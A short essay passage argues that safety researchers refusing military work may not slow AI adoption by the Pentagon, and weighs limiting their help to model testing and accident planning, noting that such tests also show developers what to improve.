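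Safety researchers may not slow the race much by refusing to work with the military. Seven companies accepted classified work without Anthropic, and in September Stanley said up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform. The military would probably go on adopting AI even if every safety researcher stayed away, and it would know less about how AI systems fail. Researchers could limit their help to testing models and planning for accidents. That would not entirely avoid the problem, because when a test shows what a model cannot yet do, its developers also learn what to improve.
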